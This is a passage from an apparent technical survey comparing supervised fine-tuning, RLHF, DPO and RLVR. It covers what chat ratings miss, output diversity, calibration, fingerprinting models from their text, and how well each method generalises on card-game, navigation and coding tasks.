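The last design uses the same number of answers as the first and is far more informative, but it requires training ten models. The calculation treats the spread between seeds as known, but with so few models it would have to be estimated, and the true margins would be wider. When test noise is negligible, the number of seeds needed per process is about $2\left((1.96+1.28)\,\sigma/\Delta\right)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put their own figures into this formula, with $\sigma$ at 4.4 points, and found that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm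 their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points, both of which were beyond their budget.

Identifying how a single unfamiliar model was trained is harder still. Suppose an evaluator has measured the model's sycophancy perfectly and knows the average rates for SFT and RLHF models, which differ by one standard deviation of the rates across seeds. If both sets of rates follow a bell curve, the best possible guess about the model's training is right 69% of the time. If the averages are three standard deviations apart, it is right 93% of the time. Combining nine independent behaviours, each separated by one standard deviation, also gives 93% accuracy. But to learn those averages and spreads, the evaluator would need many models whose training is known.

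An evaluator may also correctly recognise a model for the wrong reason. Chang and colleagues found that, given another model from the same pretraining run for comparison, they could identify which of 75 runs a model came from 98% of the time using only failure rates on a random 50 of their prompts. All of the models had been through the same SFT and DPO recipe, so the differences that identified them came from pretraining.

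## Training experiments scored by chat ratings

In early 2023, several groups built cheap chat models by fine-tuning open base models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Researchers who checked these claims found models with similar chat ratings but very different abilities.

### Copying ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, gathered roughly 87,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers, most of which users had posted online. They used SFT to train GPT-2 and Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on this data. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which, and rated around 70% of the imitations' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

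The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, and there the same training made the models worse than their own base models:

| Accuracy on Natural Questions | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| After SFT on general ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After SFT on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The imitation models had mostly learned its style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 98% of the imitation model's answers authoritative in tone, up from 57% for the base model. When asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list and a closing summary, much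 as ChatGPT did, but the technical content was wrong. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject were unlikely to notice the errors.

This is good evidence that chat ratings can miss a large difference, but weak evidence about imitation as a method. ChatGPT had a stronger base model as well as RLHF, and either could explain its lead. Format may also explain part of the drop below the base models, because the benchmark counts only exact matches and a chatty answer can be marked wrong for its form. Training in the last row of the table used the same objective as in the row above it and raised accuracy, so the coverage of the examples mattered a great deal. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model, in which SFT generalises to new prompts if the kinds of answer they need were common enough in training.

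A model can get good chat ratings after training on very few examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran SFT on a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 1,000 carefully chosen examples and no preference learning. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

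The LIMA paper includes only small checks beyond chat ratings. Of the model's answers to 20 unfamiliar kinds of prompt, 45% were graded excellent, compared with 50% for 50 prompts drawn at random. The model responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious prompts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The paper shows that SFT alone can match or beat an RLHF model in human ratings, but not whether the two models would be equally safe or robust. The two models also had different base models.

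### SFT and RLHF from the same base

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) removed that problem by starting every method from LLaMA 7B. They compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16, in which the SFT model generates 16 answers and a reward model selects one. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, which helps separate the effects of the two. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

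Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on summarisation and instruction following. For summarisation, they trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they took existing models from AlpacaFarm and tested them on familiar prompts, on AlpacaEval, and on a harder set in which each prompt contained several steps. RLHF beat SFT on every set, but it was already ahead on familiar inputs, so its higher scores on unfamiliar ones don't show that it generalises better. A fairer measure is the generalisation gap, the score on familiar inputs minus the score on unfamiliar ones. RLHF and SFT had similar gaps on summaries and AlpacaEval, and RLHF's gap was clearly smaller only on the prompts with several steps. Kirk and colleagues call the results mixed once they allow for performance on familiar inputs.

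Their finding about variety was stronger. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the wording and the meaning varied. To compare meaning they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. On both measures, RLHF summaries of the same post varied much less than SFT summaries. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. Best-of-16 did not have this second effect, so the reward model alone can't explain it. A third measure, of contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference, and neither did early trials on instruction following.

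A stronger KL penalty reduced the variety of the model's outputs further and also lowered the quality of its summaries. In theory, it should have restored variety by holding the model closer to the SFT checkpoint. Some of the lost variety must therefore come from how PPO training runs in practice, not from the optimum of the RLHF objective.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the move from Reddit posts to news with newer models and more methods. One of these was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries that a judge preferred to human ones, after training on Reddit data alone:

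| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

SFT and GRPO score 3 points apart on Reddit posts but almost 23 apart on news. DPO, PPO and GRPO score about the same on news, but their scores on Reddit posts span 45 points. PPO's negative gap doesn't show good generalisation, because its score on Reddit posts fell 15 points below that of the SFT model it started from. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop partly to forgetting, given PPO's known instability.

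The results differed for the second base model, Olmo 3 7B. Moving to news lowered GRPO's score by 8.3 points and SFT's by 4.1, and changed DPO's by at most a point. Before this training, Llama had scored only 16 on news and Olmo 39, so Llama had far more room to improve. Reinforcement learning therefore outperforms SFT on unfamiliar inputs in some settings, but its advantage depends on the base model at least as much as on the method.

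The 2026 results also complicate the link between RLHF and low variety. On the embedding measure, where higher means more varied, Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on the Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO, much as one would expect from Kirk's results. Karouzos and colleagues then replaced the human preference data with news summaries from a larger model, treating these as the preferred answers. Variety fell to 0.07 or 0.08 with offline methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of answers, but only to 0.22 and 0.25 with the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO.

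About 10% of the summaries by models trained on the larger model's output followed a single template beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written summaries. These models also had the highest win rates. Each summary read well on its own, and a judge that sees one summary at a time cannot detect the repetition.

### Four preference methods outside familiar territory

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared preference methods by scoring several qualities separately rather than giving one overall verdict. They started from the AlpacaFarm SFT model, based on LLaMA 7B, and trained it with PPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety examples. KTO learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and needs no reference model.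 A much larger Llama model judged the answers for factuality, safety, conciseness and proactivity (offering a constructive alternative when refusing). It agreed with human experts 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity.

The clearest differences were in safety. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request, with little randomness in the sampling:

| | Requests like those in training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
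|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The BeaverTails and DataAdvisor datasets were not used in training. On familiar requests, the KTO model looks slightly safer than the PPO model, but on DataAdvisor it gives unsafe answers to more than a third of requests, compared with almost none for the PPO model. Every model wrongly refused at most 2.2% of harmless prompts, so the PPO model's result doesn't come from refusing everything.

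The SFT model had seen only ordinary instructions, while the preference methods also had the safety data, so the top row is not a fair test of imitation. Best-of-16 had a reward model trained on the safety data but could only choose among the SFT model's answers, which explains why it helped so little. The four preference methods shared their data and starting checkpoint, so comparing them is much fairer. The two unfamiliar sets contain 700 and 1,000 requests, too many for the choice of prompts to produce gaps of 30 points by chance. But each method had its own learning rate and regularisation strength, and the figures don't account for differences between seeds. Janiak and colleagues point out that PPO's performance also depends on its reward model.

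Factuality varied far less. The methods scored about the same on familiar prompts, and their scores fell by 12.5 (KTO) to 17.3 points (PPO) on AlpacaEval. Janiak and colleagues describe SFT as the worst at generalising in factuality, but its drop of 14.1 points was the second smallest of the six. Their description could still be true of the absolute scores. DPO was the most proactive on unfamiliar requests, largely because it wrote long answers, which also lowered its conciseness score. PPO had the best balance of proactivity and conciseness.

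These experiments show that models with similar scores on familiar prompts can behave very differently on others, and that the choice of training method is one plausible cause. An outside evaluator has the reverse task of inferring the training from the behaviour.

### Low variety and overconfidence as clues

Kirk's results suggest that a model that gives much the same answer every time has probably been through RLHF. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) supports this for mathematics, where both SFT and reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers, but reinforcement learning reduced it much more.

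But SFT can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, fell from 0.184 to 0.024 when SFT continued until the training loss was almost zero. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the Think and Instruct lines of Olmo 3 through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think line lost most of its variety during SFT and the Instruct line during DPO. Reinforcement learning then made the Think model's answers more varied in meaning on most tasks. An evaluator who took low variety as a sign of preference learning would have been wrong about which stage caused it in the Think model.

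The embedding measure is also imperfect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. The measure had a correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of meaning and 0.14 with their ratings of form, the latter too low to distinguish from chance. Combining several measures may help, since *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect variety in single tokens and variety in whole answers differently.

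Calibration is a more principled clue. A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Suppose a model meets many questions that it can't tell apart, where A is the right answer to 70% of them and B to the rest. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to A. The average SFT loss on correct answers is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=0.7$. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the average reward is

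$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which keeps growing until the model always answers A. A KL penalty pulls it back, but not to the right place. With a reference model that is split evenly and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum is $p=0.98$. Only a $\beta$ of about 0.47 would give 0.7, and then by coincidence.

Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares SFT, GRPO and DPO on Qwen3-4B, using identical data. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, and the other two made calibration worse. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), SFT lowered the average difference between confidence and accuracy to about 7% on one task and 4% on another, and the benefit carried over to unfamiliar data. GRPO models were 3% more accurate on average but remained extremely overconfident. That comparison mixes the effect of the loss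 with that of the output format, because the GRPO models reasoned in writing before answering and the SFT models gave only a label. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Tülu 3 8B and a Mistral line through their training stages and reports that DPO and RLVR increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times.

Overconfidence is thus some evidence of preference learning or reinforcement learning, but not proof, because *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that instruction tuning, which often means plain SFT, also harms calibration. Good calibration can also mislead an evaluator into ruling these methods out. The Qwen model in *Know When You're Wrong* was already a finished chat model before the experiment began, yet it was well calibrated after a final round of SFT. Calibration is therefore at most a clue to the last stage of training.

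Length is even less reliable. The original AlpacaFarm PPO model wrote long answers, but Janiak's PPO model, trained with the same algorithm on data that included safety examples, tended to write shorter answers than the SFT model.

### Recognising a model and recognising a method

Models are easy to tell apart by their text. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each one. It was right 97.1% of the time on new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Classifiers were still right 88.9% of the time after the researchers shuffled the words in each answer, and 91.4% after another model paraphrased the answers.

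Two further experiments show where these habits come from. Sun and colleagues ran SFT on two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the pair apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then trained two copies of a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on the Llama chat model's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time. Since both copies were trained with SFT, the difference came from whose answers they imitated. A classifier of this kind might well label a pure SFT model as its RLHF-trained teacher.

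An evaluator who only wants to know whether two models differ can use a statistical test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one to check whether a company that offers a model through an online interface is serving the model it advertises. The test takes about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both the reference model and the online one, and computes

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

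where $y$ and $y'$ are two reference answers to a prompt, $z$ and $z'$ are two answers from the online model, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If answers from the same source match at 8 positions on average and answers from different sources at 5, then $D = 8 + 8 - 10 = 6$. To see whether that could be luck, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks how often the shuffled groups give a value as large.

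With that many answers, the test's median chance of detecting a model that a provider had compressed or watermarked was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial versions of Llama models, for under a dollar per check, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles.

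The test is too sensitive to identify a training method. It reacts to fine-tuning on any subject, and to compression and watermarks, which involve no further training. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes using the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models and warns that a pass applies only to the prompts sampled.

Post-training as a whole detectably changes a model's output. Sun and colleagues could tell the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B apart 96.8% of the time. Qiu and colleagues found that the most distinctive features of 18 recent models were the stock phrases that open and close an answer, while the general content was much the same. In two training pipelines they followed stage by stage, such habits appeared during SFT, and preference learning then strengthened some and weakened others, so the final models' distinctive habits reflect both stages.

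A classifier that recognises the training method itself would also work on base models and data sources that were not in its training data. For example, researchers could train ten base models on answers from several teachers, once with SFT and once with DPO, then fit the classifier on the models trained from nine of the bases and test it on those trained from the tenth. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues ran a test like this. Without one, high accuracy may only mean that the classifier recognises particular models or their teachers.

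*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to identifying a behavioural trace of a single training method. When a model has practised a prompt during RLVR, its reasoning becomes more similar from one answer to the next. An evaluator can measure this from text alone by sampling several solutions to a prompt and comparing their structure. The method is meant to detect whether a particular prompt was in the training data, so an evaluator using it to detect RLVR would need to guess some of the practice prompts. They would also have to rule out SFT on a few near-identical solutions, which could narrow the reasoning in the same way.

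## Training experiments on tasks whose rules change

A model may answer a familiar kind of question well because it has learned the underlying rule or because it has memorized the usual answers. To tell which, researchers train a model on a task with one rule, then state a different rule in the prompt and check whether the model follows it. One set of such experiments in 2025 led to the influential claim that supervised fine-tuning makes models memorize, while reinforcement learning helps them generalize.

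### One hand under two rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a card game they call GeneralPoints. The model gets four playing cards and must combine their values, using each exactly once, into a formula that equals 24. In training, the prompt says that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, it says that they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. Here is one hand under both rules:

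| Ace, 3, king, 6 | Value of the king | A correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Training rule | 10 | 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24 |
| Changed rule | 13 | (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24 |

A model that applies the stated rule and can do the arithmetic will solve the hand under both rules. One that always counts kings as 10 will give the first formula both times, but that formula is illegal under the changed rule because the hand then contains no 10.

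The researchers first used SFT to teach Llama 3.2 Vision 11B the answer format. From that checkpoint, they trained one copy with more SFT on expert answers and another with PPO, using equal computation. A program scored each of the PPO copy's formulas, so this was a form of RLVR. A correct formula earned 5 points, a legal formula with the wrong total lost 1, and a formula with numbers not in the hand lost 2. The model had up to five attempts per hand and was told when one failed.

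They also trained models to follow directions through city streets. The training prompts used compass directions, such as "northwest", and the test prompts used "left" and "right". Both tasks came in a text version and an image version. The table gives the percentage of hands solved, or of navigation steps that were correct, under the changed rule:

| | Shared starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RLVR |
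|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RLVR raised every score and SFT lowered every score. The same happened when the rule stayed fixed and the images changed. For example, training on black suits only raised the score on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2% with RLVR and lowered it to 13.7% with SFT.

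With RLVR, the model solved only 3.5 more text hands in every hundred, so "generalizes" is a strong word for that result. A loss of spatial ability would not explain a fall as steep as the one in navigation, from 80.8% to 1.3%. In one failure, an over-trained checkpoint answered "northwest" when the prompt allowed only left and right turns.

Chu and colleagues considered whether the expert answers were too uniform, so they ran SFT on flawed attempts together with the checker's messages. The score under the changed rule still fell. They concluded that memorization comes from SFT itself rather than from its data.

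Without the initial SFT, RLVR failed to improve the base model, which wrote long, unstructured replies that earned no useful reward. RLVR also couldn't restore the performance of a checkpoint that had been through far too much SFT. It helped more when the model got more feedback. The gain under the changed rule was about 0.5 points when the model had one attempt per hand and 6 points when it had ten.

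### Fixed prompts and bare answers

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to change the data other than training on flawed attempts. They used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They first reproduced the collapse, then examined it with a trick test in which the prompt stated a new rule but the scorer applied the old one. After ordinary SFT, Llama solved none of the hands in which face cards counted as 5. It solved 68% under the trick scoring, almost as many as the 71% it solved under the training rule, so it could still do the arithmetic but ignored the stated rule. The training data would naturally lead to this, because the rule was the same in every prompt and never helped to predict the answer. Qwen was an exception on the card game, solving 23% of hands under the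 new rule and 1% under the trick scoring, so ignoring the rule can't be the main reason for its losses.

The first remedy was to vary the rule during training, for example by letting jacks, queens and kings count as 7, 8 and 9 in some prompts. The second was to train on worked reasoning instead of bare formulas. These are the percentages of hands that Llama solved:

| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
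|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, both | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RLVR | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varied prompts largely fixed the failure on the rule that face cards count as 5, but they raised the score to only 6% on the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, probably because values above 10 never appeared in training. That test requires new arithmetic as well as attention to the rule, and worked reasoning produced nearly all the improvement on it. In the original card experiment, the lack of reasoning in the answers seems to have mattered more than the fixed prompts that Lin and colleagues emphasise.

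To get the worked reasoning, Lin and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3 8B, on the same task with reinforcement learning, sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones. The successful SFT models were therefore imitating solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning. This shows that the SFT loss can pass on a skill that generalizes, but not that a developer could have obtained the skill without reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves, which inflates the results in every row of the table.

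### What long imitation loses

The comparison also depends on when SFT stops. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) saved the Llama vision model at many points during SFT on the card game and started RLVR from each. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, the same as off-distribution.) The score under the changed rule peaked early, at around checkpoint 140, then declined while the score under the training rule kept rising. The loss on new hands under the training rule kept falling, so the usual warning sign of overfitting, a rise in that loss, never appeared.

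RLVR recovered some of the lost ability, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and it generally did not surpass the early SFT peak. At those checkpoints the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training hands. Reinforcement learning needs such a mixture of successes and failures, which is easiest to see in GRPO. For a group of answers to one prompt, GRPO gives answer $i$ the weight

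$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others −0.38. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, every answer equals the average and the prompt has no effect on the model.

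RLVR thus filters out prompts that are too easy or too hard. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) credits this filter with part of RLVR's advantage over SFT in models that handle images, and proposes filtering SFT data the same way.

Jin and colleagues' result weakens the original claim, because Chu and colleagues compared RLVR with the end of a long SFT run rather than with its best point. But a developer can find that point only by testing under the changed rule, because the training loss doesn't show where it is. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours SFT slightly.

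The pattern held on broader benchmarks. Jin and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen2.5 7B with reasoning examples, followed by RLVR on mathematics, and tested the model on six benchmarks outside the training domain:

| | SFT checkpoint with the best average | End of SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Following precise instructions | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
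| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |

The average hides an uneven recovery. RLVR restored almost nothing in following instructions, yet on MMLU-Pro it went well past the earlier SFT checkpoint.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that would predict such losses. They trained a small Qwen2.5 chat model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and for GRPO, which had no KL penalty. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier scores on six unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost much more.

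Forgetting depended on how far a model had moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to prompts from the new task. In a small image network that the researchers could train to completion, a curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In the language models it accounted for 71%. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58% in the image network.

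The image task shows why the two methods move different distances. The network sees a handwritten digit and has to say whether it is even or odd, and any even label counts as correct for an even digit. Suppose it starts with the probabilities in the first row below (the numbers are invented). The other three rows are all perfectly accurate:

| | Label 2 | Label 4 | Label 6 | Odd labels | KL from the start |
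|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Same proportions, no wrong labels | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Always 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |

Reinforcement learning samples the network's own labels and strengthens the correct ones, so it tends to keep the correct labels in the same proportions to one another. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the smallest change that removes every error keeps these proportions, and that under simplifying assumptions reinforcement learning converges to the nearest perfect solution. SFT moves the network towards whatever labels the data contain. If the annotator always wrote 6, the network would end up in the last row.

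The proof and the table use $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$ predicted forgetting best. In the image network, the two predicted forgetting almost equally well, accounting for 93% and 96% of the variation.

If forgetting depends on distance, SFT on well-chosen labels should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. The researchers calculated the nearest perfectly accurate set of labels for the image task, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

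### Whose answers the model learns from

RLVR differs from ordinary SFT in two respects that are easy to confuse. It trains on the model's own answers, and it also learns from the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry task with four training methods:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Learns from correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own fresh answers | "1–0 Reinforce": forgets little | GRPO: forgets little |
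| Answers from elsewhere | SFT: forgets more | SimPO: forgets more |

SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. "1–0 Reinforce" amounts to SFT on the correct answers among the model's latest samples. 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT, so the difference was due to the source of the answers rather than to learning from mistakes.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast when shortening a model's reasoning. SFT on continually resampled answers shortened the reasoning without losing accuracy, while SFT on a fixed dataset shortened it only modestly and accuracy fell substantially. In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted the SFT loss and rewrote the demonstrations to resemble the model's own outputs. The resulting models generalized better than those trained with DPO or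 SimPO.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticises many comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning for measuring only whether a model keeps old skills, not whether it can apply a new one in unfamiliar settings. It also points out that these comparisons often fail to separate the effects of optimisation, data quality and the strength of the base model.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, directly measured how far new learning spreads. They trained Qwen3 4B on 64 programming problems and compared checkpoints that solved the same share of them, because otherwise a method could look better at transfer just by having learned more of the training set. They then tested each checkpoint on four kinds of problem, each further from the original than the last. The first kind requires the same program in C++ instead of Python. The second keeps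 the underlying problem but changes the story, for example from a maze in a video game to a railway under maintenance. The third is a different problem that needs the same family of algorithms, and the fourth has no deliberate connection to the original.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, for checkpoints that solve about 60% of the training problems:

| Training | Training problems | In C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
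|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| SFT on solutions by GPT-OSS 20B | 60 | 28 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 60 | 40 | 34 | 29 | 31 |
| RLVR (GRPO) | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |

All four trained models score the same on the training problems. Three were trained with the same SFT objective and the fourth with RLVR. On unrelated problems, the model trained with SFT on its own solutions scores within 4 points of the RLVR model, while SFT on solutions from GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, leaves the model worse than before training. The more predictable the training solutions were to the original model, the better the SFT model did on these unrelated problems. The solutions' perplexity, which would be 1 if the original model predicted every token with certainty, was 1.30 for its own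 solutions, 2.51 for the reference solutions and 4.29 for those from GPT-OSS.

On the C++ versions, however, SFT on the model's own solutions did no better than SFT on reference solutions, and RLVR kept a 14-point lead. One reason RLVR beat SFT on reference solutions is that an average of 17.6% of that SFT model's C++ programs failed to compile, against 5.5% for RLVR. But compile errors can't explain the whole gap, because SFT on the model's own solutions lowered the failure rate to 6.8% without solving more problems.

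The advantage on distant problems is less certain than it looks in the table, because each level of distance has only 64 problems. The gap between the two kinds of solution appears at all four levels of matching, but these aren't independent confirmations because the checkpoints come from the same training runs. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained on 256 problems, the methods they compared performed similarly on the two most distant levels, and RLVR still led only on the nearer ones.

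### Giving SFT as much data

RLVR also typically trains on several answers per prompt, while SFT often uses one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* removes this difference in an experiment that trains Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and tests it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RLVR with eight answers per prompt raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

SFT with one correct answer per prompt did about as well as RLVR in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. It did better there with answers from the RLVR model than with answers from the larger Qwen3 14B. More answers then closed the gap:

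- With about 39,000 answers, as many correct ones as RLVR had sampled, SFT came slightly below RLVR.
- With about 138,000, as many as RLVR had sampled in total, it matched RLVR. Some 98,000 of these had wrong final answers, though they may contain useful steps.
- With 138,000 answers, 90% from the RLVR model and 10% from Qwen3 14B, it beat RLVR.

The researchers attribute the benefit of larger datasets to rare solution methods, which small datasets tend to miss. They had another model label the methods in each answer. Models trained on larger datasets used rare methods more often on the other tasks and solved more questions with them.

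The result is a counterexample to the slogan, with two qualifications. Most of the winning mixture came from a model already trained with RLVR, so SFT was again copying the products of reinforcement learning. On a second base model, Qwen3 8B, the best mixture was half from each source and only tied with RLVR. It scored 42.6 against 42.5, and a new seed can easily change a score by more than that.

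Answer format may also explain some of the gap between one-answer SFT and RLVR. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the model trained on one answer per prompt from Qwen3 14B scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because the scorer failed to find its answers. The RLVR model scored 45.7%, and this difference alone adds 3.7 points to the gap in the twelve-task average.

### The objective or the answers

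The answers used in training explain more of the gap than the objective does. Changing only the training data, while keeping the SFT loss, raised performance under new rules in the card game from 0% to 89%. When Shenfeld and colleagues kept the source of the answers the same and changed whether the method learned from mistakes, forgetting hardly changed. These results contradict the conclusion that SFT memorizes by nature.

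What the training answers contain and how many methods they cover matter, as well as how close they are to the model's own style. Llama learned the card game very well from a different model's reasoning, and including some outside answers helped in the largest SFT experiment.

There is also a reasonable argument that the objective matters, because many problems have several correct solutions. The hand ace, 2, 3, 4 gives 24 as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and as (1 + 2 + 3) × 4. An SFT example of the first formula lowers the probability of the second, as Jin and colleagues point out, whereas a checkable reward gives both full credit. SFT can make up for this if the data include several solutions to each problem, which may partly explain why larger datasets helped.

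The strongest remaining evidence for RLVR as a method is its 14-point lead on the C++ problems, but the training runs differed in more than their objective. GRPO used new answers sampled as the model improved, including incorrect ones, while SFT used a fixed set of correct answers from the original model. Training a third model with SFT on correct answers sampled throughout training would help show which of these differences matters.

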